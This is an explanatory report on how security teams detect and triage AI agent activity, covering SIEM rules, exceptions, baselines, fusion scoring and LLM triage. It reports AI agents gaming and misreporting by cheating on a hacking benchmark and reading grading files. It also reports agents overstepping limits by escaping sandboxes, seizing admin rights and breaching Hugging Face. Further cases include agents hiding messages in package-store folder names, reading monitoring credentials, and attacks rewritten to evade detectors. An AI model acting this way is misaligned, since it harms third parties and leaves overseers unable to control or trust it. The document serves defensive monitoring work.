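### Can security teams tell agents from people?

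These alerts would be easier to handle if a team could always see whether an agent acted. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 32% of organisations said they could distinguish agents from people "very clearly". The widely circulated claim that the other 68% cannot tell them apart goes further than the survey's wording, since that group may include teams that can do it fairly well.

In the same survey, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it, although only 25% agreed strongly. Both answers can be true if tracing an action takes an investigation, while telling an agent from a person at a glance requires a field in the log. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the survey collected 228 online responses in January 2026, and its sponsor, Aembit, helped write the questions. Respondents reported what they believe about their own systems,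 and nobody tested whether they were right.

Exabeam's *AI Is Helping Security Teams* (2026) reports that one in four of 134 visitors to the company's trade-fair booth named AI agents as the greatest threat to their organisation. This figure measures worry and doesn't show whether those visitors could spot an agent in a log.

### An agent register

The rules for IP use and cadence both rely on an agent register, and there is some experimental support for keeping one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested ways to find unapproved agents on a Windows computer. The test programs included "behavioural twins", which run like an agent but connect to a service unrelated to AI. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. A detector that also checked which service the program connected to flagged no twins and, in most runs, found every agent.

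The test was small, with 12 synthetic agents on one workstation, and it covered processes rather than pushes. But a similar difficulty arises on a code host, where a nightly script and a nightly agent can leave the same records. If they can't be told apart by their behaviour, someone has to document which is which.

The first difficulty is finding the agents. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their environments that they did not know about. Canale and Soulis's detector found an agent that works intermittently in only about one scan in three. If hourly scans were independent, eight of them would have a 96% chance of finding it at least once, but they may always miss an agent that runs for 20 minutes a night. The detector also can't find hosted agents like Farah's, because they don't run on the user's laptop.

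Keeping the register current takes more work over time. A new token has a new hash, so an agent that changes its token nightly disappears from the register each time unless the program that issues tokens also updates the register. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 20% of organisations replace agents' credentials continuously or at each use, and 33% don't know how often they replace them. The survey also found that security teams were responsible for agents' access in 28% of organisations, developers in 21% and IT in 19%, so such a register has no usual owner.

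Kale (2026), in *AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale*, suggests an easier first step: giving agent accounts a common prefix such as `ai-` or a label that queries can search for. That works for bot accounts but not for an agent that uses Dana's account. A name is also weaker evidence than a token hash, because anyone who can create an account can choose its name.

### Narrow exceptions with an expiry date

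An exception stops the SIEM from raising a particular alert under specified conditions. The Hacker News report on the Sophos data recommends tying exceptions to the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from. The report would allow exceptions for noisy downloads and oddly formatted commands, but not for access to stored credentials.

On a code host, the equivalent details are the token, the repository, the rule and the hours. In the example from the first section, the night rule had fired on twenty harmless pushes to `web-shop`. The company could silence it in at least three ways:

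| Exception to the night rule | Night pushes that still raise an alert |
|---|---|
| Any push by the account `dana` | None under her name |
| Any push with the agent's token | Pushes with Dana's own token |
| Pushes to `web-shop` with the agent's token, 2 to 4 a.m., for 90 days | Also the agent's pushes to `deploy-config`, or at other hours |

Only the third would have let the alert about `deploy-config` through. It takes a minute longer to write and needs a separate token for the agent.

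Exceptions reduce recall. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 26 types of attack and ran a set of SIEM rules on it. The rules produced 4,310 false positives a day and caught 69% of attacks. He then had the system learn which rules fired on which accounts and machines during harmless activity, and suppress those combinations. False positives fell by almost 99%, to 62 a day, and recall fell from 69% to 60%.

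That favourable trade-off held for attacks that existed when he tuned the rules. On attack types he wrote later, tuning reduced recall by two thirds. An exception is based on activity that was harmless in the past, and new attacks can match it.

An expiry date limits that damage but also creates work. If 200 agents have two exceptions each and every exception lasts 90 days, someone has to review about 4.4 a day, nearly as many as the 4.8 false alerts in the opening example. A company can reduce this work by ending an exception automatically when the agent's task closes, and by asking the agent's owner, rather than the analyst, to justify a renewal. If the owner doesn't answer, the exception lapses and the alerts resume, which is safer than leaving them suppressed.

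### Why not exempt everything an agent starts?

The simplest exception would cover every process that a known agent launches, but it would hide activity like that in a case from July 2026. Elastic examined a Mac on which a developer used Claude Code, some of the time with permission prompts turned off.

On 23 July, shells started by the agent repeatedly tried the login page of a web address belonging to a free tunnel service. When the page responded, they sent a username and password and fetched a spending summary. The same session opened a tunnel through Cloudflare, which made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet without changing the firewall. To keep the tunnels running, it also installed LaunchAgents, small files that make macOS start programs automatically. One was set to check every 60 seconds.

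An intruder could have done all of this to keep access to the laptop, or a developer could have done it with the agent's help to reach a home-made dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic's analysts left both explanations open because the evidence was inconclusive.

No single rule covered the whole sequence. Two rules fired on the network connections, one on the LaunchAgents, one on a search for running processes, and another when an AI tool started child processes. An exception for everything under Claude Code would have silenced all of these rules and might also have hidden where the activity began. A second tunnel program first ran under a shell and later under `launchd`, the part of macOS that starts background programs. If the `launchd` run had triggered the first visible alert, the analyst would have had no obvious link back to the agent.

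Elastic recommends keeping alerts on tunnels, exposed passwords and automatic startup even when the parent process is a trusted agent. It treats an agent starting a program, on its own, as background that helps establish when events happened and what caused them.

That policy still allows narrow exceptions. For example, Claude Code reads its own login token from the Mac's password store, which Elastic notes is documented behaviour. A company can exempt that exact command and still get an alert for an agent that copies the entire password store, as one did in Fishbein's review.

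The same reasoning applies to pushes. Exempting every push made with the agent's token would hide those the agent made because a hostile bug report misled it, those in which the agent went beyond its task, and those made by someone who had stolen the token.

### Baselines for each agent

Several vendors propose giving each agent its own behaviour baseline. Willbanks (2026), in *What Makes Agent Activity Harder to Detect*, a post from Exabeam's marketing department, argues that comparing an agent with its own past can reveal first-time actions and slow changes that a single-event rule would miss. Hunt makes a similar case for Securonix's product but concedes that a deviation may only reflect a legitimate change in how people use the agent.

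The argument is reasonable, and the cadence tests in the previous section depend on it. But neither vendor reports a false-positive rate or recall, and there appear to be no public independent measurements of these products on coding agents. Kale recommends a 30-day baseline for each agent so that teams stop ignoring fixed limits, but also gives no measurements.

Canale's simulation is the nearest substitute, though it tests neither coding agents nor a commercial product. His baselines modelled normal behaviour for each person, device, service and job. They caught 56% of attacks at 317 false positives a day, but only 7% when he limited false positives to ten a day. Baselines may do better as one input among several, which the next section covers.

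An agent needs some weeks of history to establish a baseline, and one that a developer creates for a single afternoon will never have it. Baselines can also fail together when agents share a model. If the provider releases a new version that makes the agents commit more often, all 200 baselines could become wrong on the same morning. A company can record the date of each model change and suspend the rate and spacing tests for a few days, while the checks on repositories and files continue.

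Kale's sample rule raises an alert when an agent contacts a service outside its baseline set. A set built only from past behaviour can include services the agent should never have contacted, whereas a register lists only those the owner approved.

### Matching alerts to tickets

A ticket can contain the reason an agent did something unusual. If 90% of the harmless hours that trigger the earlier rule have a matching ticket, and the SIEM suppresses the alerts for those hours, false alerts fall from 4.8 to 0.48 a day.

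Some harmful work will also have a ticket, such as work that starts from a hostile bug report. If 30% of harmful hours have a matching ticket, filtering out alerts for ticketed work cuts false alerts by 90% and raises precision from about 2% to about 12%, but it lowers recall from 90% to 63%.

Matching alerts to tickets misses fewer real incidents if a match lowers an alert's severity instead of closing it, and if the SIEM checks who wrote the ticket and which repository it names. For example, a ticket from an outside user that mentions only `web-shop` should not count as an explanation for a push to `deploy-config`.

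Developers have to do some of the extra work, since they must open tickets for small jobs they would otherwise just start. If many don't bother, a missing ticket is no longer a useful sign of anomalous behaviour.

Canale tested rules that look up data in the on-call schedule, the device inventory and the register of software builds. These rules still produced 4,310 false positives a day, compared with 4,640 for simple fixed patterns. This isn't a clean comparison, because the set with lookups also included extra rules that count events, but it does suggest that lookups will not fix rules that fire too often to begin with.

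### Grouping alerts

Grouping puts related alerts into one case so that an analyst reads them together. It doesn't correct the rule's errors, but it reduces how often someone has to start a new investigation. A burst that sets off a rolling hourly check twelve times becomes one case. Codex's blocked downloads, which set off two different rules within ten minutes, also become one case. The alerts from Elastic's Mac make sense only when read together.

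The agent session is usually the best unit for grouping alerts into cases. Where the log has no session identifier, as with Dana's agent, the SIEM can group alerts by token and start a new case after an hour without activity. Grouping by account is worse for a shared bot, because the work of six developers would end up in one case.

Grouping alerts can add a real alert to a case that someone has already dismissed. If the SIEM keeps a single open case for night pushes under Dana's name, the push to `deploy-config` appears as item 21 in a list of harmless repairs. A case should therefore reopen, or a new one should start, whenever an alert involves a new repository, a new network or a higher severity. Waiting to collect related alerts also takes time, so high-severity alerts should go to an analyst immediately, with context added afterwards.

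### Replaying old logs before release

A team can test any kind of rule on last month's log, as it should with a burst limit. This is probably the easiest remedy, and it catches the worst mistakes, such as a limit that would raise 257 false alerts a day.

Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of history. A month of logs from 200 agents contains 144,000 agent-hours. If the rule fires on none of them, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 144,000, or 1 in 48,000, assuming the hours are independent. Confirming the rate of 1 in 53,000 needed for 50% precision takes 33 days without a false alert. GitHub keeps Git events for seven days, so a company with 200 agents that never stored its event stream has about 34,000 agent-hours to test on.

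The replay also needs the register as it was when the pushes happened. If Dana added a repository on 1 September and removed it on the 20th, a replay with today's register would count the approved pushes between those dates as false positives. Saving a dated copy of the register each day prevents this and costs very little.

Old logs can also make a rule look more accurate than it is. Axelsson suspected that a large test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the American defence research agency, had this problem. The testers introduced new attacks but apparently kept the ordinary traffic much the same, so the test would not have revealed how many false alarms a detector could cause if it defined normal traffic too narrowly. Given the rapid growth in AI-related alerts that Fishbein reports, last month's agents may be a poor sample of next month's. A sensible compromise is to run a new rule silently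 for two weeks after the replay before letting it interrupt anyone.

Someone should read the alerts from a replay before writing exceptions for them. At a rate of one harmful hour every ten days, a month of logs contains about three harmful hours, and a team that assumes all past activity was harmless would write exceptions that suppress the alerts for them.

A replay gives little information about recall, because nobody has labelled those three hours. To measure recall, the team has to stage some misbehaviour, for example by using a registered test token to push a harmless file to a repository outside its list. Ten such attempts are enough to find a rule that doesn't work at all, but too few to establish a figure like 90%, since a rule that catches nine out of ten could have a true recall anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

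## Controlled tests of detection pipelines

A simulation allows a much larger test than ten staged pushes, because it can contain hundreds of attacks and its author knows which events belong to each one. Canale used his simulation to compare eleven kinds of detection method, from fixed patterns to language models.

### A simulated company with 35 log sources

Canale modelled his company on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The company has 200 employees, 343 managed devices and 166 production machines. Its 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day, including logins, code reviews, software builds, network connections and system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file).

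Two of the 26 attack types resemble misuse of a code host: submitting an unreviewed change, and running a build from unreviewed code on a production machine. Canale also planted harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers dealing with an outage. Each main run lasted 36 hours. The methods learned normal activity from the first 12 hours, and Canale scored them on the remaining 24.

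His main measure, recall within ten false positives a day, holds every method to the same false-positive limit. He started with the highest-scoring alert, worked down the list until false positives would exceed ten a day, and calculated the share of attacks those alerts had revealed.

| Method | False positives a day, all alerts | Recall, all alerts | Recall within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
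| Untuned correlation rules | 4,310 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Rarity-weighted fusion, untuned | 30 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Tuned correlation rules | 62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Tuned rarity-weighted fusion | 11 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Tuned graph fusion | 19 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Correlation rules combine fixed patterns with lookups and counts over time. Tuning them with exceptions raises their recall within the budget from zero to 52%. Fusion, which combines several weak signals into one alert, adds another 11 percentage points, or 19 if it also follows links between identities. Most of the improvement therefore comes from tuning, which needs no new type of software.

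The measure somewhat overstates performance, because each method's cutoff is chosen with knowledge of which alerts are real. Canale also set the cutoffs on three runs and tested them on seven others. Recall stayed within a point for the tuned fusion methods but fell eight points for tuned rules. However, each tuned fusion method exceeded the budget of ten false positives a day in two to four of the seven runs, so tuning doesn't guarantee that a team will stay within it.

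None of these methods tests commit cadence directly. The closest is an Isolation Forest, which detects unusual combinations of values. It used hourly event counts and the share of events outside 7 a.m. to 8 p.m., and found 3% of attacks within the budget. A sequence model that used the order of events but not the time between them found 4%. Both results are discouraging, but the Isolation Forest pooled all accounts of the same type, so a baseline for one agent doing one job could do better.

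### How fusion combines a cadence signal with an IP signal

With fusion, a rule that fires adds to the risk of the account or machine involved, and the SIEM raises an alert only when that risk is high enough. The version that Canale recommends gives less weight to rules that fire often:

```
w        = s / (1 + f / 10)
new risk = 1 - (1 - r) * (1 - w)

s = score of the signal, from 0 to 1
f = number of times a day that the rule fires
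r = risk before the signal
```

The second line is the formula for the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs, which keeps the risk below 1 however many signals arrive. Risk halves every six hours. An alert requires a risk of at least 0.7, and either two different signals or one signal with a weight of at least 0.5.

Suppose an IP rule and a cadence rule both give a score of 0.8. The IP rule fires twice a day, so its weight is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. The cadence rule fires 200 times a day, so its weight is 0.8 / 21, or 0.04. If both fire on the token of Dana's agent within a few minutes, the risk is 1 − 0.33 × 0.96, or 0.68. Because the cadence rule fires so often, it adds only about 0.01 to the risk, which stays just under the limit and triggers no alert.

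| Cadence rule fires | Its weight | Risk with the IP signal | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 times a day | 0.04 | 0.68 | No |
| 70 times a day | 0.10 | 0.70 | Just |
| 20 times a day | 0.27 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 5 times a day | 0.53 | 0.84 | Yes |

A cadence rule therefore has to fire fairly rarely before it can support another rule, which is a good reason to add conditions such as a missing ticket. Repeated signals can also push the risk over the limit. By the formula, three cadence signals in quick succession would raise it from 0.67 to 0.70, so the team should group repeated signals from one burst before fusion counts them.

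Weighting by rarity works poorly when unusual activity becomes common. In one of Canale's tests, fusion detected 70% of attacks that used a new malicious program. When employees also installed 300 new harmless programs a day, it detected only 5%, because the rule for new programs fired so often that its weight fell sharply.

Rule 3, which covers a person's token being used from a new cloud network, could fail in the same way in the month when developers start using hosted agents. Separate rules for registered and unregistered tokens would help, because each would have its own firing count.

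Graph fusion also passes 40% of a signal's weight to linked identities. Suppose a process on the company server triggers a signal with a weight of 0.67, and the token of Dana's agent already has a risk of 0.67 from the IP rule. The token receives 0.27 from the server, which raises its risk to 0.76 and causes an alert. Identities with more than 150 links don't pass risk on, because otherwise one signal on a widely shared system would make hundreds of accounts look suspicious. An office proxy would probably exceed that limit.

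The links helped mainly with attacks that left evidence in several layers of the company's systems, such as its administration tools and its production machines. Recall within the budget rose from 62% to 81% for those attacks, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks confined to one layer.

Links need accurate records of who owns what. When Canale removed the device inventory, false positives from untuned fusion rose from 31 to 51 a day, because the system then treated a person and their laptop as separate entities. The agent register would serve the same purpose for agents as the inventory does for devices.

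### Language models that close alerts

Canale also tested language models for triage, the first decision on whether an analyst needs to see an alert. He gave Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 the alerts from untuned fusion, along with up to 25 of the events behind each alert and facts such as the person's role and usual hours. A model could close an alert by judging it benign with a confidence of at least 0.7.

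In a two-day run, false positives fell by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to 2.7 with flash-lite and 3.3 with Gemini 4. But of the 39 attacks that fusion had detected, flash-lite closed every alert for 17 (44%) and Gemini 4 for 12 (31%). Overall recall fell from 53% to 30% with flash-lite and 37% with Gemini 4, a loss that a team measuring only the share of false positives removed would have missed.

The models did better when a fixed policy limited which alerts they could close. In Canale's recommended pipeline, all alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more and all rare and severe signals go to analysts. The model can close the others only if its confidence is at least 0.9. Over three runs, this pipeline detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these 127, 102 would have reached analysts whatever the model decided, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. It also reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.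 On three new runs, however, it lost four attacks, and the pipeline's recall was 57% instead of 61%.

Requiring high confidence to close an alert explains only part of the improvement. It kept four attacks from being missed but added 2.5 false positives a day. Better input mattered more. On one run, recall after Gemini 4's triage was 37% for plain fusion and 67% for tuned graph fusion, with the same number of false positives. Graph fusion tends to raise alerts on several identities for one attack, so the attack can still be detected if the model wrongly closes one of them.

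Training a model on past alerts doesn't necessarily make it safer. Canale trained a small open model and tested it on types of attack he had left out of the training data. The model wrongly closed 36% of the attack alerts after one pass through labelled examples, and 13% after a second pass. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, made the model worse in all six attempts, and it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of the attack alerts.

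The reward may be the cause. Closing a harmless alert earned 1 point, closing an attack lost 1 point, and sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point. If `p` is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it earns `1 - 2p` on average and sending it to an analyst earns `p / 2`, so closing earns more whenever `p` is below 40%. Canale could not confirm that the model had learned this. But if only 2% of a company's alerts are attacks, a model with no other information would earn the most by closing them all.

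Attackers can also put misleading text in log fields that they control, so a company shouldn't let a model's verdict override a fixed rule.

### From the simulation to real companies

One person wrote the attacks, the rules and the scoring, although he has published the code so that others can check it. The simulated company also logs every system and has complete tables of which accounts, devices and services belong together, while Dana's company has neither full logging nor complete tables. None of the subjects were coding agents, so the figures support fusion as a general method but don't show how well it would detect a misbehaving agent.

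Attacks are also far more common in the simulation, at about 35 a day for 200 people. With one harmful event every ten days, as in the earlier base-rate example, and ten false positives a day, tuned graph fusion would have a precision of about 0.7%.

Like the tuned rules, the recommended pipeline does poorly on new types of attack. It found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types that Canale had in mind when he tuned the rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types he wrote afterwards. Few companies have seen enough agent incidents to tune rules on them, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to a first deployment.

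Results on real logs were worse still. Canale ran his methods on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a test team attacked the network. When limited to ten false positives a day, they produced only one correct alert, which covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. On system records that DARPA collected from a computer under attack, graph fusion detected all three labelled attacks, but with 109 false positives a day. No method detected any of the three within the limit of ten a day.

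Canale's methods may be poorly suited to this kind of data. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed for system records. It learns how a program with a given name normally behaves and looks for programs whose behaviour doesn't match their name. The paper reports better results than six earlier detectors on datasets from DARPA programmes, but its measures differ from Canale's, so the results are not directly comparable.

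### More logs or the agent's instructions?

Vendors and researchers disagree about what a SIEM lacks for monitoring agents. Sharad, writing for Splunk, argues that behavioural analytics already provides most of what is needed, and calls the difficulty of seeing agents "a telemetry problem before it is a modeling one". Telemetry means records such as an agent's tool calls and the resources it uses. His evidence is a planned training session in which Splunk's product catches a simulated attack.

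Canale's results support part of this position. When he removed the logs of what programs did on production machines, the recall of rarity-weighted fusion fell from 72% to 28%. Removing performance metrics and request traces, which made up 14% of all events, had no measurable effect. The type of records a company keeps therefore matters more than the number.

The simulated SIEM received the logs of 39 bulk data thefts, but the recommended pipeline missed every one because it had no baseline for data volumes. After Canale added a baseline for each account, table and hour, the pipeline found 29 of the thefts.

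Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, argues that logs come too late. By the time a SIEM query fires, the attack has already succeeded, whereas an instruction such as "summarise this file and send it to this address" contains the plan before anything happens. He supports this with a result from information theory. If an attacker's goal affects the log only through the instruction and the agent's actions, each later step can lose information about the goal but cannot add any:

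```
I(goal; instruction) >= I(goal; actions) >= I(goal; log)
```

`I` measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality is correct, but its assumption fails in two of the four explanations for Dana's push. A thief with a copied token gives the agent no instruction, so the thief's goal affects the log directly. If the agent exceeds its task without an attacker, there is no hostile goal to find, and "repair failing tests" doesn't mention `deploy-config`. The inequality also doesn't measure how well a detector can use the information in the text.

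The argument about time is stronger, but the delay depends partly on how often the SIEM processes events. When Canale's fusion processed events as they arrived, it took a median of three seconds to detect an attack. In five-minute batches it took just over four minutes, and in hourly batches about 39 minutes. If a push to `deploy-config` changes live servers immediately, even three seconds is too long, and only a check before the push could prevent the damage.

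### Attacks spread over many sessions

Azarafrooz's benchmark tests whether a language model can recognise an attack that is split across sessions. In one scenario, a theft is spread over six conversations. The user asks the agent what data is available, then has it describe the configuration files, read one, write a summary, encode it, and send the result to an outside address.

The benchmark contains 26 attack scenarios, 14 ordinary scenarios and 14 harmless scenarios that resemble attacks. Each scenario has a written policy on what the agent may do. Azarafrooz compared three detectors that ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on different input. The first judged each session separately, the second received every message in order, and the third received up to 50 messages that a ranking program scored as most surprising.

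He then made the attacks harder to find. Another model rewrote each session the first detector had flagged, up to six times, until it passed. The model had to keep details such as file paths and web addresses unchanged.

| Input to the model | Original attacks found, of 26 | Rewritten attacks found, of 26 | False alarms on ordinary work, of 14 | False alarms on look-alikes, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
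| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Every message | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The model found no more attacks when given every message than when given one session at a time. Azarafrooz attributes this to harmless messages diluting the evidence. The context window was not the limit, since the longest scenario filled only about 15% of it. If he is right, a company that sends all its agents' prompts to a SIEM and asks a model to look for attacks will probably get poor results unless it selects the relevant messages first.

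The benchmark doesn't settle the dispute with Splunk, because all three detectors read instructions. Azarafrooz calls the SIEM an analogy, not the system under test. The benchmark also doesn't show that inspecting instructions catches attacks in time. The detector that reads every message produces its result after the last one, and Azarafrooz concedes that the figures for selected messages are not a strict test of detection before the harmful step.

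The samples are also small. For the rewritten attacks, the 95% confidence interval with selected messages (54% to 86%) overlaps the one with every message (32% to 68%). Zero false alarms in 14 ordinary scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, which would be far too high for everyday use. The scenarios are synthetic, and the judge and the rewriter both come from Anthropic. Azarafrooz, who works for Intrinsec AI, says readers should treat the numbers as directional.

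### What an agent's own record omits

An agent's record can leave out much of what happened, even when the company collects the whole record. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, then refreshes the cache. The agent's record shows one command that finished successfully, but the computer's system calls show that a program opened the key file and connected to an unfamiliar server.

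Their tool runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of every program it starts. Fixed rules raise an alert when a program does one of the following:

- reads passwords or private keys
- changes or deletes files outside the agent's working folder
- gains extra privileges or runs from an untrusted location
- connects to a server that the task doesn't allow

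To test the rules, Bühler and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex harmless tasks and skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. They chose five attacks: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a back door. Codex ran each task five times with a malicious instruction and five times without it.

Codex carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with a malicious instruction. The rules detected 14 of those 18 attacks, a recall of 78%, and raised no alerts in the other 32 runs. They caught every completed attack of four types but none of the back doors.

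In the back-door attack, the script added a malicious remote to the repository's Git settings. A remote is a server address that Git can push to. The change stayed inside the agent's working folder, where the rules allow edits, and the agent never pushed to the new address. A push there would not have appeared in the company's GitHub audit log, because it would have gone somewhere else. It would have triggered AgentSpy's network rule, unless the address was on a server that the task allowed, such as GitHub itself. Bühler and colleagues suggest a separate rule for new remotes in tasks that have no reason to add one.

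The 32 clean runs produced no false positives, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 9% per run. The runs also covered only five tasks, whereas Sophos saw rules fire on ordinary agent work across its customers' computers.

A second experiment suggests how often agents exceed their tasks when nobody attacks them. Bühler and colleagues had three models attempt 77 tasks three times each. They looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which all three attempts passed the tests, and judged that in 16 of them the agent had done something unrelated to the task. In eight cases it had contacted an irrelevant online service, and in six it had read the files used to grade its work. A rule that treated every departure from a task as an incident would therefore create a lot of work.

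The same experiment supports separate baselines for each type of task. Bühler and colleagues scored the similarity of the commands, files and servers in different runs from 0 to 1. With one of the models, three attempts at the same task averaged 0.60, compared with 0.30 when the set included an attempt at a very different task. The researchers did not measure commit times.

### Which records would explain the push to `deploy-config`

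The three kinds of record have different gaps. The table assumes that the company has collected all three kinds for Dana's agent and that GitHub's IP logging is on.

| Explanation | Instructions and text the agent read | System calls on the company server | GitHub's audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana extended the task | Her new instruction | The agent's push | A push from the usual address |
| The agent exceeded its task | No request for this repository | The agent's push | A push from the usual address |
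| Hostile text misled the agent | The hostile text | The agent's push and any scripts it ran | A push from the usual address |
| A thief used the token elsewhere | Nothing about the push | No matching push | A push from an unfamiliar address |

Sharad's position fits the last row best, because the SIEM needs only a complete log and a rule for IP addresses. Azarafrooz's position fits the third row, where the hostile text is the most direct evidence. An analyst can distinguish the first two rows only with both Dana's instructions and a record of what the agent did.

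Dana's company can collect all of this because it runs the agent on its own server. Farah's company uses an agent hosted by the provider, so it can get prompts and tool calls only if the provider offers them, and it will probably never see the system calls.

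## What the alerts showed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, and looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the open internet. They installed software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's research network that keeps copies of software libraries.

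Both companies later described what their monitoring had detected. In its technical report, published in August, OpenAI gave dates for its alerts and conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The people who received the alerts had to make decisions similar to those at Dana's company, although these agents were not repairing tests.

### Four warnings in eight weeks

People, rather than a detection rule, seem to have raised the first warning. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI mentions no response to this.

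On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert for a port sweep, in which a program tries to connect to many machines to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory the evening before and kept them until their own activity overloaded the server and took it offline late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They rebuilt it, closed the holes they knew about and let the security tests resume on 7 July. An agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

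The alert that started the full response came at 12:03 on 19 July, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls (requests about accounts, roles and permissions) linked to Artifactory's roles. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, and had found OpenAI's Artifactory address while investigating. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.

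The table matches these steps to the four blind spots from the first section: a record missing from the SIEM, a record that doesn't identify who acted, a rule based on wrong assumptions about behaviour, and an alert that nobody acts on.

| Date | What staff learned | What followed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | The agents continue | Warning not acted on |
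| 27 June | An ExploitGym run caused a port sweep | The run continues | Alert not acted on |
| 5 July | After an outage, an unauthorised account comes to light | Rebuild, then new tests | Probably missing records in the nine days before |
| 19 July | Artifactory's roles make unusual calls | Staff stop the runs | None for this alert, but probably missing records for the earlier attack |
| 20 July | Credentials match those stolen from Hugging Face | The companies connect their cases | Records that don't identify the actor |

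The decision on 27 June looks worse now than it probably did at the time. Agents taking a hacking test can be expected to probe machines, so the test was a ready explanation for the alert, much as an open ticket explains a burst of pushes. But it didn't explain why agents that should have been isolated from each other were exchanging messages.

The responders' findings from June also did not reach the right people. According to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or what it meant. If the company had grouped its cases by server, the new alert would probably have reopened the June case.

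Before the outage, on 26 June, the agents created two accounts with administrator rights. A fixed-pattern rule for new administrators could have caught both within minutes, but OpenAI doesn't say whether Artifactory's logs reached its SIEM, so this period is harder to classify. OpenAI has since started building a common monitoring baseline across its research environments, which suggests that coverage had been uneven.

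The 19 July alert detected calls from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Its report describes no alert from its own monitoring on the break-in itself. Five and a half hours passed between the 19 July alert and the first stopped runs, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

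### One credential for many agents

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential by design. A log entry with that credential shows that some agent made the request but not which one. If the log contains 100 uploads, an analyst can't tell whether one agent made them all or 100 agents made one each.

A behaviour baseline has the same problem. Suppose 10,000 agents share a credential and each makes 20 package requests an hour, or 200,000 in total. If 50 of them also start sending 20 messages an hour, each of the 50 has doubled its activity, but the total rises by only 0.5%, which is too little for any sensible limit on the total to catch.

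A shared credential also makes it hard to respond to one agent, because revoking the credential cuts off every workload that uses it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads during the July rebuild, when the server was already down, but this didn't give the agents separate identities. OpenAI's timeline for 8 and 9 July includes anonymous requests to the rebuilt server, so some log entries may have had no name. A separate credential for each run would have let responders trace a request to one agent and block only that agent.

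Investigators can sometimes use other records, such as the network address of an agent's sandbox at the time, to work out which agent acted. The agents' messages also contained names, often based on their tasks. But the agents chose those names, so the names are about as reliable as the author line of a commit.

OpenAI's scale is unusual, but many other organisations also run their agents on shared accounts. If six agents share an account, an analyst may still be able to ask six people what their agents were doing, but this is not feasible with thousands.

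### Messages that looked like package requests

When a program requests a library by its path, a package store fetches it and keeps a copy in a folder. The store receives large numbers of requests with long, odd-looking names. In May, the agents left each other notes as text files. After the rebuild, they put their messages in folder names, which other agents could read by listing the folders. One folder name began `zzASK_V8BIGINT392B_FROM_V8REG_OS1608` and contained a question from one agent to another.

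That example comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the incident on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research. It counted more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of about 570 an hour. That is heavy traffic for a message board, but it could easily be a small share of a busy package store's requests, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

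Most of the rules in earlier sections would have missed these messages. The agents connected from their usual sandboxes to a server they used every day, so a rule for new addresses or networks would not have fired. A permissions check would have passed too, because an agent could create the folders with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, as METR explains. The messages did not have to leave OpenAI's network.

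A rule that assumes agents only install packages will miss other uses of the store. This blind spot comes from a wrong assumption about behaviour, in this case the behaviour of software rather than people. A better rule might fire when an agent directly creates a folder or uploads a file. OpenAI dated the first message after the rebuild from a logged request to create a folder, so the logs contained evidence that such a rule could use. Some legitimate tools may make similar requests, and a team would have to test the rule on old logs to find out how many.

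### Signals and correlation at Hugging Face

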